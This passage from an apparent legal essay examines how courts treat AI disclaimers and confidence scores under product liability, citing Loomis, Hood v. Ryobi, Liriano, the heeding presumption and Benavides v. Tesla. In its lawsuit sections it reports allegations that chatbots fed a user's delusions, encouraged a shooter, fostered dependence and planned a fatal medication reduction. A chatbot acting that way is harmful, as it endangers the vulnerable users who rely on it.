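These cases show that officers can make an arrest despite a clear notice or policy, but not how often that happens, because wrongful arrests attract lawsuits and reporters while an officer who reads the notice and drops a weak lead rarely draws attention. No published study appears to compare similar investigations with and without the notice. The cases also do not show that habituation was to blame, since the detectives in Detroit may have read the notice and believed that the photo line-up satisfied it.

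When Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024, it agreed to stricter rules that bar its police from arresting someone based on a face-recognition match alone, or on a match followed directly by a photo line-up. Unlike the notice, these rules specify what does not count as further evidence.

### The caution required in *State v. Loomis*

Judges in Wisconsin receive a longer warning about COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely defendants are to commit further crimes. COMPAS rated Eric Loomis as high risk, and the judge who sentenced him to prison referred to that rating. Loomis appealed, partly because the program's developer kept its method secret, so he could not challenge the score's accuracy.

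In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence but required future reports that give judges COMPAS scores to include a written caution. The caution must explain that the method is secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups and not high-risk individuals, and that some studies have raised the question of whether the program overstates the risk posed by minority offenders. It must also state that nobody had yet validated the program on Wisconsin's population and that its developer did not design it for sentencing. The court also told judges not to let a score determine a sentence and to explain which other factors support their decision.

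The caution is more informative than a chatbot's disclaimer, and a judge reading it for the first time might learn something important. But it is the same for every defendant, so it cannot help her decide which scores to doubt, and it gives no guidance on how far to adjust them. A 2017 Harvard Law Review comment predicted that the caution would do little to make judges more sceptical, partly because it gives them no way to judge how serious the criticisms are. Li and colleagues' experiment with city photos gives some support to that concern, because people warned about an overconfident AI also rejected more of its correct advice.

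It is unknown whether the caution has changed any sentences. It could not have affected Loomis's sentence, because the court introduced it only on appeal. The sentencing judge also said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Researchers could compare how closely sentences followed COMPAS scores before and after the July 2016 ruling, but no such study appears to have been published.

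## When the law treats a warning as adequate

Courts ask whether the maker gave users reasonable information about the product's risks, and seldom measure how many people obey the warning. A warning that most people no longer notice can therefore still be legally adequate. A product can be defective because its warning is inadequate, and an adequate warning can protect the maker in a lawsuit.

### The duty to warn

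American product liability is mostly state law, and state courts draw on two summaries of it by the American Law Institute. InDret's *Defectiveness distinguished from dangerousness* reprints the main rules of both. Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, from 1965, makes a seller liable for an unreasonably dangerous defect even if the seller took every possible care. Under its comment j, a seller who gives a warning may assume that people will read and heed it, and a product that is safe for anyone who follows the warning is not defective.

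Section 2(c) of the Restatement (Third), published in 1998, treats a product as defective if it lacks reasonable instructions or warnings about foreseeable risks. Under comment i, courts should consider a warning's content and clarity, the intensity of its wording, and the kinds of people likely to use the product, rather than apply a formula. Under comment l, a warning that leaves much of the risk in place does not excuse a maker for rejecting a safer design that was reasonably available.

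Courts also consider how specific a warning is and whether people are likely to see it. The two main kinds of AI disclosure have different weaknesses:

| What courts consider | "No bleed, 85% confident" | "AI can make mistakes" |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Gives a chance of error, but no advice on what to do about it | Gives neither the rate nor the kind of error |
| Specificity | Applies to one scan | Applies to every answer |
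| Prominence | Appears beside the result | Usually appears in small print |
| Intensity | Sounds reassuring | Sounds mild |
| Audience | A trained doctor, but not the patient | Anyone, including children and people who are ill |

It is easy to overlook how reassuring a confidence score sounds. A doctor would probably find "15 in 100 patients with this reading have a bleed" more alarming than "85% confident there is no bleed", though both describe the same risk. Accuracy also matters, because a developer could hardly call an inflated score a reasonable warning.

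### Short and clear: *Hood v. Ryobi*

Wilson Hood removed the blade guards from his new power saw because they stopped the blade from passing through a thick piece of wood. He worked without them for about 20 minutes, until the blade flew off, severed part of his thumb and cut his leg. At least seven warnings on the saw and in its manual forbade using it without the guards. Hood had read most of them, but he thought the guards only kept fingers and clothing away from the blade. He argued that Ryobi, the maker, should have warned that the blade could come off.

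Writing for a federal appeals court in *Hood v. Ryobi America Corporation*, Judge Wilkinson (1999) rejected this argument. He wrote that Maryland law does not require "an encyclopedic warning". Courts applying it weigh the benefits of more detail against the drawbacks, which include labels so long that nobody reads them. Ryobi's warnings were clear, and anyone who obeyed them would have avoided the injury.

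Under the ruling, AI developers would not have to describe every possible error, such as each way the scan reader can miss a bleed. But Hood's warning contained an instruction he could have followed, "operate only with guards in place", while neither "85% confident" nor "AI can make mistakes" contains one. A doctor who understands the 85% figure perfectly and sends home all 100 patients with that reading still sends home 15 who are bleeding. If the screen added "have a specialist read any scan below 95%", the doctor would have an instruction to follow, and the developer would have a much better claim to comment j's protection.

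A vague warning may not be adequate. Wilkinson contrasted Hood's case with *Klein v. Sears* (1992), in which a Maryland court found warnings such as "never leave tool running unattended" too vague to excuse a maker for selling a saw without blade guards.

### A safer way: *Liriano v. Hobart*

Luis Liriano was 17 and had worked at a grocery shop for one week when its meat grinder caught his hand. His employer had removed the safety guard, and the machine carried no warning against using it without one. Hobart, which made the grinder, argued that the danger was obvious. Courts generally do not require warnings about obvious dangers, since people already know about them.

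In *Liriano v. Hobart Corp.* (1999), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the verdict against Hobart. The judges reasoned that a warning can inform people of a safer way to do something as well as point out a danger. A driver who can see a steep hill learns nothing from a sign reading "Danger—Steep Grade", but she may be glad of one that directs her to a flatter road. A jury could therefore find that Hobart should have told workers that guards existed and that the grinder should be used only with one attached.

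On this reasoning, "AI can make mistakes" resembles the steep-grade sign. In Kelley and colleagues' survey, only 2% of Americans thought generative AI never makes mistakes, so a court might treat the danger as obvious and the notice as adding nothing. The duty to mention a safer way could remain. For a question about a drug dose, that might mean telling the user to ask a pharmacist before changing the dose. OpenAI's advice to "check important information" partly does this, but users must still work out what is important and how to check it. The hospital's doctor already knows that she can ask a specialist, but she may not know that the software performs badly on small bleeds, or that the developer's own tests support a second reading when the score is below a certain level.

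Bowbeer and Killoran (1999) attacked the decision in a law review article, *Liriano v. Hobart Corp*. Both represented the industry's side, and Bowbeer was a lawyer for the manufacturer 3M. They predicted that makers would cover their products with advice about alternatives, and doubted that a label would have helped Liriano, who could not read English. The grinder had come with a label about keeping fingers out, but the label was gone by the time of the accident. The same court later limited the practical effect of its ruling. Winston & Strawn's *Second Circuit Upholds Dismissal in Meat Grinder Injury Case* describes a worker who said he had never seen a warning on his grinder. He lost because nothing in the record suggested that the lack of a warning had caused his injury.

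Some of these objections are weaker for software. A chatbot can display a warning in the user's language that will not fall off. Bowbeer and Killoran also worried about the cost of finding the owners of old machines to warn them. The Restatement (Third) requires a warning after sale only if the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk, can identify users who are probably unaware of it, and can reach them effectively, and if the risk is serious enough to justify the effort. A developer that runs its AI online can reach every user with one update. If it learns that the AI's confidence scores are too high at a trauma centre, it will struggle to argue that telling the centre would be too expensive.

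### The heeding presumption

An injured person normally has to prove that an adequate warning would have prevented the injury. This is difficult because it depends on how the user would have responded to a warning they never received, and the user may be dead. In some states, a rule called the heeding presumption makes it easier. If the warning was missing or inadequate, the court presumes that the user would have read and followed an adequate one. The maker must then produce evidence that the user would have ignored it.

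In a 1984 decision quoted in JD Supra's *50 State Heeding Presumption Survey*, Kansas's highest court explained that the heeding presumption benefits a manufacturer whose warnings were adequate and amounts to a presumption of causation when they were not. If a court in a state with this presumption found "AI can make mistakes" adequate, the developer could say that it was entitled to expect users to check the AI's answers. If the court found the notice inadequate, it would presume that the injured user would have checked after reading a better one.

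An Ohio appeals court recently insisted on settling whether warnings were adequate before faulting people for not following them. A student sat at the back of a Yamaha boat, near its exhaust, then jumped into the water and drowned. Her estate blames carbon monoxide. The trial court ruled for Yamaha, largely because the boat's operator and the student had not followed warnings in the owner's manual. According to Porter Wright's *Not the passenger's responsibility* (2025), the appeals court reversed because nobody could reasonably expect a passenger to read the manual. It also questioned whether the labels on the boat were specific enough and in the right place, although they complied with industry guidelines. A jury must still decide whether the warnings or the design caused her death.

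The Ohio judges called the cushions, cupholders and radio controls near the exhaust "anti-warnings" because they encouraged people to sit there. A chatbot's fluent, detailed answers could count as something similar. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers without making them better at spotting wrong ones. A court that followed the Ohio approach could weigh the small print under an answer against the way the whole answer is written.

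JD Supra counts 16 states that expressly recognise the presumption, some only in limited circumstances. California and Florida, where people have brought several of the main chatbot lawsuits, are not among them. But chatbots are available everywhere, and as Hoffman (2017) points out, companies that sell nationally have to plan for the states whose law most favours plaintiffs. One is Missouri, whose supreme court has repeatedly upheld the presumption.

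In some courts, including Georgia's, a person who never read an inadequate warning generally cannot show that its wording caused the injury. A chatbot user who never noticed the disclaimer would therefore have trouble suing there over what it left out. She would have a better argument that the developer put it where she was unlikely to see it.

### Why Nevada rejected it

Pamela Rivera started smoking in 1969, when American cigarette packets carried only a general health warning. Explicit warnings about lung cancer appeared in 1985, but she kept smoking until she died of cancer in 1999. Her husband sued Philip Morris over the earlier warnings, and a federal trial court applied the heeding presumption and ruled that Philip Morris had not overcome it. The court then asked Nevada's supreme court whether the state recognized the presumption.

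Justice Saitta (2009) wrote in *Rivera v. Philip Morris, Inc* that Nevada law does not presume a consumer would have followed an adequate warning. Nevada requires plaintiffs to prove causation, and Rivera's husband had only speculative evidence that his wife would have heeded a more specific warning. The court also found the presumption illogical, since warnings "often go unread or, where read, ignored".

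Experiments support that description. The students in Vance and colleagues' study obeyed a familiar notice much less often after three weeks. Even a new disclaimer may have little effect. Taken at face value, the disclaimer that Bo and colleagues tested on logic questions would have stopped only about one in five of the people who would otherwise have followed wrong advice. An injured person must ordinarily show that a warning would more likely than not have made a difference. A plaintiff whose only evidence was that result would fall far short of this standard, but one who had the benefit of the presumption could still reach a jury.

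The presumption is therefore a poor prediction of how chatbot users behave, but courts that keep it also have policy reasons. Saitta quotes a New Jersey decision that calls it a "powerful incentive" for makers to warn properly. Without it, a maker could omit a warning and then benefit from the difficulty of proving what the warning would have done. Bowbeer and Killoran reply that makers would only add more self-serving labels, and that the injured person knows more than the maker about whether she reads warnings. The second point is less convincing for chatbots, because the developer may have a record of how the user responded to earlier advice to check an answer or see a doctor.

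A court that doubts whether people read warnings should also hesitate to let a maker rely on them. Nevada's court refused to presume that Rivera would have heeded a better warning. It also rejected the idea that a warning is enough to meet a maker's duty, which is to ensure that its products are not unreasonably dangerous.

### Whether more warnings help

James Henderson and Aaron Twerski argued in *Doctrinal Collapse in Products Liability* (1990) that failure-to-warn claims are too easy to make. After an accident, anyone can write a sentence that might have prevented it, and adding that sentence seems to have no drawback. In a passage that Bowbeer and Killoran quote, they criticise the assumption that warnings "can often be improved upon but can never be made worse". A federal appeals court had similarly observed in *Cotton v. Buckeye Gas Products* (1988) that each added item "dilutes the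 punch of every other item". In a review of the research, Frantz and colleagues (1999) noted that the problem extends across products, since people who see too many warnings may pay less attention to all of them.

This is a good argument against longer disclaimers, and also against the short ones developers already use. A notice under every answer draws attention away from warnings that appear only when an answer is doubtful.

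Howard Latin drew another conclusion from people's limited attention in *"Good" Warnings, Bad Products, and Cognitive Limitations* (1994). He argued that even careful people cannot read, remember and apply every warning they meet, so courts should not let a well-written warning excuse a product that could have been safer. Latin worried about users who bear the loss when a good label fails, while Henderson and Twerski worried about makers who pay for injuries that no label would have prevented. Both concerns favour safer design, and Henderson and Twerski later drafted the Restatement (Third), whose comment l puts safer design before warnings.

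The two have since proposed a stricter requirement for warning claims. According to Jotwell, an online review of legal scholarship, the injured person would have to propose a "reasonable alternative warning", just as someone who challenges a design must usually offer a better one. For AI, this could make a warning's adequacy testable. A developer can show two versions of a notice to thousands of users and count how many check the AI's answers, which the maker of a saw could rarely do. An injured user could then ask why the developer never ran the test, or why it ignored the result.

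### Design before warning

Comment l describes a machine with a dangerous cutting point that workers might touch by accident. A label reading "keep hands and feet away" does not defeat a claim that the maker should have added a guard. Wilkinson accepted this principle in Hood's case, writing that "we are all afflicted with lapses of attention". Hood still lost his design claim because he had deliberately taken the saw apart. Someone who forgets the small print under a chat window is more like the worker who touches the cutting point. A hospital that switched off the software's safety checks against the developer's instructions would be the nearest equivalent to Hood.

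The hospital's patient could propose that the software should send uncertain scans to a specialist. Suppose it marks 1,000 scans "no bleed", 900 of them with 99% confidence and 100 with 85%. If both figures are calibrated, there are 9 missed bleeds among the 900 and 15 among the 100. If a specialist reads the 100 doubtful scans and finds 12 of the 15 bleeds, that is about eight extra readings for each bleed found. Reading the other 900 would take at least 100 for each. A jury might well consider sending the 100 a reasonable alternative, and sending the 900 too expensive.

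The calculation is possible only because the software gives doubtful scans lower scores. A useful confidence score can therefore count against its developer in court, because displaying "85%" shows that the developer could identify doubtful readings and chose to pass them on.

For a chatbot, the safer design might be to decline to answer. Developers can build models that do so more often, since leading models differ widely in how often they guess. But declining more often also means losing some right answers. Gemini 4 Carbon gave fewer wrong answers than Claude Opus 5.5, but also fewer right ones. That loss would be minor where a wrong answer could kill someone and the user could easily call a pharmacist instead, but for trivia it might make the product worse.

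Referring cases to a person can also be a way to avoid responsibility. Tschider (2024), in *Humans Outside the Loop*, argues that companies use human supervisors to absorb liability for systems that the supervisors do not understand and cannot effectively correct. She writes that people "have become the safety in otherwise unsafe systems". Her objection is weaker if the specialist reads the scan afresh and has time to do it well. It is much stronger if the software sends 100 extra scans to a doctor who was already too busy to check them, because the doctor may do no better than the software on them.

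Under comment l, an adequate warning is normally enough when no reasonable design would remove the risk. But a warning that was adequate when models could not identify their own doubtful answers may not protect a developer once its competitors' models can.

### Whether AI is a product

Product liability generally covers products, not services, and courts have often treated software as a service. The most important ruling so far concerns Character.AI, an app in which people talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued its developer after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. She alleges that he had become obsessed with a chatbot and told it about suicidal thoughts. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the company argued that product liability did not apply because its app is software, not a physical object.

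In May 2025, a federal trial court in Florida rejected that argument. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (2025) explains that the court treated the app as a product to the extent that the alleged defects arose from its design rather than from the ideas its characters expressed. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes the ruling as part of a trend that began with lawsuits over addictive social media, in which judges consider how software works instead of whether it is tangible.

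The ruling did not establish that the app was defective or that it caused the boy's death. The company had asked the court to dismiss the case before trial, so the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. The court later refused to let the company appeal at that stage, and Character.AI has since settled (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). Other courts may follow the decision but do not have to.

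The line between design and ideas is hard to draw when the complaint is that an answer was wrong. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, holding that product liability does not cover the ideas in a book. A developer could make the same argument about a chatbot's false statement about a drug. The injured user would have a better case against design choices that affect every answer, such as omitting a confidence score or letting the model respond to questions it cannot answer reliably.

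No court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT is a product. In February 2026, a San Francisco court grouped several lawsuits against OpenAI under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), but the title is not a ruling on that question. OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service" in those proceedings, according to the National Law Review. In April, a federal judge in California let another case against OpenAI continue. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT fed the delusions of a man who killed his mother and himself. The judge decided only that a similar case in a state court was no reason to stop this one, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

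Whether ChatGPT is a product or a service matters less for claims about warnings than for claims about other defects. If a court called it a service, people could no longer sue for strict product liability, but they could still sue for negligence, which also requires reasonable warnings. Wilkinson noted that Maryland law applied virtually identical principles to Hood's claims of strict liability, negligence and breach of warranty.

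### Lawsuits over chatbots' medical advice

Three people or families sued OpenAI over medical advice from ChatGPT in the second half of 2026, and no court has yet ruled on their allegations. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a pastor alleges inaccurate advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, parents allege that the chatbot designed a schedule for their daughter to reduce the medication keeping her alive. In CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026), the plaintiff alleges that the chatbot's advice on treating his mental health broke California law.

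In two of these suits, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT gave medical advice that only a licensed professional may give. A better disclaimer would not fully answer that claim, because warning patients about mistakes does not make it lawful to practise medicine without a licence. Failure to warn is a separate claim, which lawyers often bring alongside a claim about the product's design. The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025 after their teenage son's suicide, plead both claims, each under strict liability and under negligence. They allege that OpenAI knew ChatGPT could make vulnerable users dependent on it and did not warn those users or their parents.

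A woman sued OpenAI in Florida over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack. That defence is harder to use against someone who followed ChatGPT's advice about his own health, because OpenAI's help pages acknowledge that the chatbot can be confidently wrong.

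If the pastor claims that OpenAI failed to warn him, OpenAI can point to its notice that ChatGPT makes mistakes. He could answer that the notice did not mention the danger of delaying urgent care or suggest a safer option, such as calling a doctor about his symptoms. He could also argue that the spiritual guidance undercut the notice by making the advice seem more trustworthy. But neither California, where he sued, nor Florida, where he lives, recognises a presumption that users would have heeded an adequate warning, so he would probably have to prove that a better warning would have led him to go to hospital sooner.

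## Assumption of risk and shared fault

A person who proves that a warning was inadequate or a design defective can still lose some or all of the damages because of their own conduct. The developer may argue that the person knew of the danger and accepted it, a defence known as assumption of risk, or that the person's carelessness contributed to the injury, which usually reduces the damages. Both arguments depend on what the injured person knew and did, so they largely fail when a patient is injured and only the doctor saw the disclosure. The developer can still use the disclosure to shift blame to the doctor.

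### Express, primary and secondary assumption of risk

In express assumption of risk, a person agrees in advance not to hold someone liable for a danger, as when a skydiver signs a release form. A doctor does not make such an agreement by reading a confidence score of 85%, so a developer that wants this protection has to rely on its terms of use.

The other two forms arise from people's conduct, and the California Supreme Court's decision in *Knight v. Jewett* (1992) is a leading account of them. Kendra Knight was playing touch football at a Super Bowl party when Michael Jewett, another guest, ran into her and stepped on her hand. Surgeons later amputated her little finger. The court ruled for Jewett because people playing a sport owe each other only a duty not to cause injury intentionally or through recklessness far outside the normal range of play, and Jewett had at most been careless.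 This is called primary assumption of risk. The whole claim fails because the defendant had no duty to protect the claimant from that danger, whether or not the claimant had considered the danger.

In secondary assumption of risk, the defendant owed a duty and breached it, and the claimant knowingly faced the resulting danger. The court used skiing to show where a duty begins. A resort need not flatten the bumps on its slopes, because they are part of the sport, but it must keep its towropes in good order. If a skier sees that a towrope is fraying and rides it anyway, that is secondary assumption of risk.

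The secondary form of assumption of risk is more relevant to confidence disclosures than the primary form. An AI developer could invoke the primary form by arguing that occasional errors are inherent in AI, as bumps are in skiing. This argument has some support, since California has applied the primary form outside sport, to bumper cars. But unlike skiers, who want the bumps, people who use AI to read scans don't want its errors. Under *Knight*, providers also have a duty not to add to the dangers inherent in an activity, so a developer whose chatbot guesses far more often than its competitors' will struggle to argue that all of its errors are inherent.

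### Knowledge, size and free choice

Under the traditional defence, the defendant must prove that the claimant actually knew of the particular danger, appreciated how large it was and freely accepted it. Because the test depends on what the individual claimant understood, even an adequate warning may not show that someone who never read it assumed the risk.

The defence is easiest to test when the person who reads the score is also the person hurt. Suppose the doctor falls and hits her head. She runs the software on her own scan, reads "no bleed, 85% confident" and goes home. But she does have a bleed, suffers brain damage and sues the developer.

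The score was a warning to her about a particular danger, a missed bleed on this scan. The defence does not require her to have known that the reading was wrong. Someone who knows a bridge may collapse can assume the risk of crossing it without knowing that it will. The developer's argument is weaker if a hidden defect caused the error. If she takes blood thinners, and the developer knew that the software often missed bleeds in people who take them, then she accepted the ordinary chance of error without knowing about the problem that hurt her.

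Calibration matters most to the second element. If only 70 of every 100 such readings are right, she accepted a risk half as large as the one she ran. The developer might reply that she would have gone home anyway, but this is speculation, because she never faced that choice. Even a calibrated score may not be enough, because she could have mistaken it for the software's average accuracy and thought an error much less likely on her own clear-looking scan.

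She did have a free choice, since she could have asked a colleague to read the scan. Employees often have less freedom. In *Smith v Baker* (1891), Joseph Smith was drilling rock for a railway contractor while a crane swung stones over his head. He knew the danger and kept working until a stone fell on him. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that continuing to work did not show he had agreed to bear the risk. New Jersey's supreme court went further in *Suter v. San Angelo Foundry* (1979). It refused to count a factory worker's carelessness against him when a defective machine injured him during an assigned task.

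On that reasoning, a warehouse worker may know the danger and its size without freely accepting it if his manager orders him into a robot's aisle whenever the robot's screen reads "clear, 95% confident." A doctor whose hospital requires her to use software that reads scans usually has more room to disagree with it, unless her schedule leaves her no time to look at the scan herself.

### From a complete defence to a percentage

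For much of the twentieth century, claimants in most American states recovered nothing if they were even slightly at fault. Most states have since adopted comparative fault, under which a jury assigns each party a percentage of the responsibility and the claimant's share reduces the damages. These states generally merged secondary assumption of risk into this system. *Knight* justifies this on the ground that when one person wrongly creates a danger and another knowingly faces it, both have contributed to the injury, so a jury should weigh their contributions against each other. Some states, including Georgia, still treat assumption of risk as a complete defence.

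Since the change, knowing about a danger no longer defeats most claims outright, but a disclosure can reduce damages in more cases. A chatbot user who never noticed the small print, and so assumed no risk, may still lose part of her damages for carelessness. In states that follow the American Law Institute's 1965 rules on defective products, she can reply that merely failing to discover a defect does not count against her. That reply is less convincing if a notice told her to check the answer.

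States also differ on what happens when the claimant bears much of the blame. Under pure comparative fault, used in California and New York, she recovers something even if she was 90% responsible. Under modified comparative fault, some states bar her claim if she was at least 50% responsible, others only if she was more than 50% responsible. Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia keep the old rule that any fault on her part normally bars a negligence claim. The table shows what a claimant with a $1 million loss would receive.

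| Claimant's share of fault | Pure | Barred at 50% | Barred above 50% | Old rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $700,000 | $700,000 | $700,000 | $0 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 67% | $330,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A disclosure that slightly changes how a jury divides fault can decide who bears the loss when the claimant's share is near the threshold for barring recovery. If damages are $1 million, moving the claimant's share from 50% to 51% saves the developer $500,000 in a state that bars claims above 50%, but only $10,000 in a pure comparative fault state.

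### Dividing the blame in the hospital

The patient in the original hospital case never saw the 85% figure, so he did not know about the risk, could not judge its size and had no chance to refuse it. Unless he did something careless himself, his share of the fault is zero, and the disclosure affects only how the others divide his loss. The percentages below are invented, and a real jury might assign a doctor more or less fault, but they show how the same disclosure can help or hurt the developer. The patient's loss is again $1 million.

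| Situation | Doctor | Hospital | Developer | Developer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software shows no score | 30% | 20% | 50% | $500,000 |
| Calibrated 85%, specialist on call | 60% | 10% | 30% | $300,000 |
| Calibrated 85%, no specialist, scanner or bed free | 10% | 50% | 40% | $400,000 |
| Software shows 85%, true figure 70% | 20% | 15% | 65% | $650,000 |

In the second row, the doctor had a true warning and a good way to act on it, so her decision to send the patient home looks worse. In the third, she had no way to act on the warning, and much of the blame moves to the hospital for not giving her one. In the fourth, the score was misleading. A hospital that employs its doctors would normally have to pay the doctor's share of the damages as well as its own.

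The patient is owed $1 million in every row, but he may not collect it all. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share, so if the developer in the last row is bankrupt, the patient loses $650,000. Under joint and several liability, he can collect the full amount from any defendant at fault, and that defendant must then try to recover the excess from the others. English law generally imposes joint and several liability where several wrongdoers cause the same injury, so a disclosure that shifts blame from developer to doctor mainly affects how the two divide the damages afterwards. In an American state with several liability, the same disclosure can reduce what the patient collects if the doctor cannot pay the larger share.

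If the doctor tells him that 15 of every 100 patients with this reading have a bleed and offers him a bed for the night, but he insists on going home, a jury could find him partly at fault. A 40% share would cut his damages to $600,000, and a 60% share would leave him with $400,000 in a pure system and nothing in a modified one. His damages could not be reduced on this basis if the doctor had seen the number on her screen but not discussed the risk with him.

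### The crash in *Benavides v. Tesla*

A Florida jury divided the blame for a fatal crash in a case where a company had warned its user and someone else was hurt. George McGee bought a Tesla Model S in early 2019, partly to help with his 100-mile drive between Boca Raton and Key Largo. Its Autopilot system could steer within a lane and control the car's speed, but the driver had to watch the road. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's pretrial *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes what happened.

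On the evening of April 25, 2019, McGee was using Autopilot on a two-lane country road, where the system was limited to 45 miles per hour. He pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured. McGee told the emergency operator, "I wasn't looking." He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet.

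Tesla had warned McGee many times. In the owner's manual, it told drivers to use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, and never to depend on automatic braking to avoid a collision, because doing so could cause serious injury or death. Each time McGee switched on the steering feature, the screen displayed a reminder to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. About 66 seconds before the crash, it also displayed a warning that cruise control would not brake while he was pressing the accelerator.

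He had not read the manual, and he had often failed to heed the other messages. In three months, the car had recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, put the car into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. Tesla had data on this misuse but neither trained him nor significantly restricted his use of the system. It also let drivers turn on Autopilot on roads where, according to its own manual, they should not use it.

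McGee's knowledge of the risk is less clear than his conduct suggests. He accepted that driving safely was his job and that the car would not stop for signs, but he also thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes and stop for a parked car. Judge Beth Bloom concluded that someone can know he is responsible for a car without understanding that it may fail to brake. Her ruling concerned Tesla's duty to warn him rather than assumption of risk, but the distinction bears directly on the defence's first element. A doctor who knows that the final decision is hers may likewise not know which bleeds her software misses.

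Bloom also declined to rule that the warnings were adequate. The on-screen messages told McGee what to do but did not mention the danger, and a jury could find that Tesla had made the electronic manual too hard to access. She let the design and warning claims go to trial.

### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025, the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, the jury valued the losses of Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million and Angulo's at $70 million, for a total of $129 million. Tesla owed its 33% share of that, plus $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate for a loss.

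| | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's share of the parents' loss | 33% of $59 million | $19.47 million |
| Tesla's share of Angulo's loss | 33% of $70 million | $23.10 million |
| Punitive damages | Against Tesla alone | $200 million |
| Tesla's total | | $242.57 million |

The other 67% came to $86.43 million. McGee had already settled with the victims and was not a defendant, so he will not pay that share under the verdict (Reuters, 2025). Tesla does not have to pay it either, though the victims could have pursued Tesla for it if Florida still applied joint and several liability to such cases. Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement offer before the verdict (Fortune, 2025).

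In a motion asking Bloom to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash because he was pressing the accelerator and because, in the company's tests, none of the top-rated cars of 2019 could have avoided the collision. The plaintiffs' experts had testified at trial that Autopilot's design made drivers complacent, and that limiting where it worked and monitoring drivers better would probably have kept McGee more alert. Bloom had explained in her earlier order that an injury can have several legal causes. In February 2026, she upheld the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026).

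Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, and several groups filed briefs supporting it in July 2026. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that a manufacturer need not warn drivers of a danger as obvious as distracted driving. Bloom had framed the danger more narrowly as relying on Autopilot to prevent a collision, which is not obvious to someone who has heard Tesla praise the system. The brief also argues that large verdicts will discourage companies from offering new safety features. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages.

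In that dispute, McGee's 67% share of the fault could reduce Tesla's punitive damages as well as the compensation it owes. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. Tesla argues that the cap should be based on its own $42.57 million share, which would reduce the punitive award to $127.71 million. If the cap were based on the full $129 million, it would be $387 million and would not reduce the award.

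### What a warning to the user does to a bystander's claim

Benavides Leon and Angulo had not agreed to anything or read any of Tesla's messages, so the warnings could not show that they had accepted any risk. The jury assigned them no fault. If McGee had been the one injured, the same verdict would have reduced his damages by two-thirds in a pure system and to nothing in a modified one. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the drivers themselves, who would recover nothing in most states under the same split of fault. Florida adopted this rule for most new cases in 2023. Warnings therefore protect a maker far better against claims by its own users than against claims by the people those users hurt.

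Bystanders can even sue a manufacturer for failing to warn the user. Bloom noted that Florida courts regularly allow such claims, and cited the case of a worker who sued a paint manufacturer for not telling the painters at her workplace that mixing its paint could harm people nearby. The hospital's patient could similarly argue that the developer should have told his doctor about the bleeds its software tends to miss.

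Tesla's warnings may still have helped the company by making McGee's conduct look worse, since a driver who has triggered 23 strikeouts is harder to excuse than one who was never warned. But jurors would probably have blamed McGee in any car for speeding, looking for a phone and running a stop sign. Because the jury gave percentages without reasons, nobody can tell how much of his 67% share came from the warnings. The figure is also a poor guide to how a jury would treat a doctor who looked at a scan and agreed with her software, because she would not have broken a rule as clear as the one requiring drivers to stop at a stop sign.

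The car's failure to alert McGee just before the crash may be more relevant to AI developers than the warnings it gave. It had detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the parked Tahoe, but it did not alert him to them or brake. Tesla says that the detection came from a "shadow mode", which collected data for future features and could not control the car, and that braking for objects outside the lane would have caused false alarms. Even so, a developer invites the same complaint if its software calculates that a particular answer is doubtful but shows the user only a general notice.

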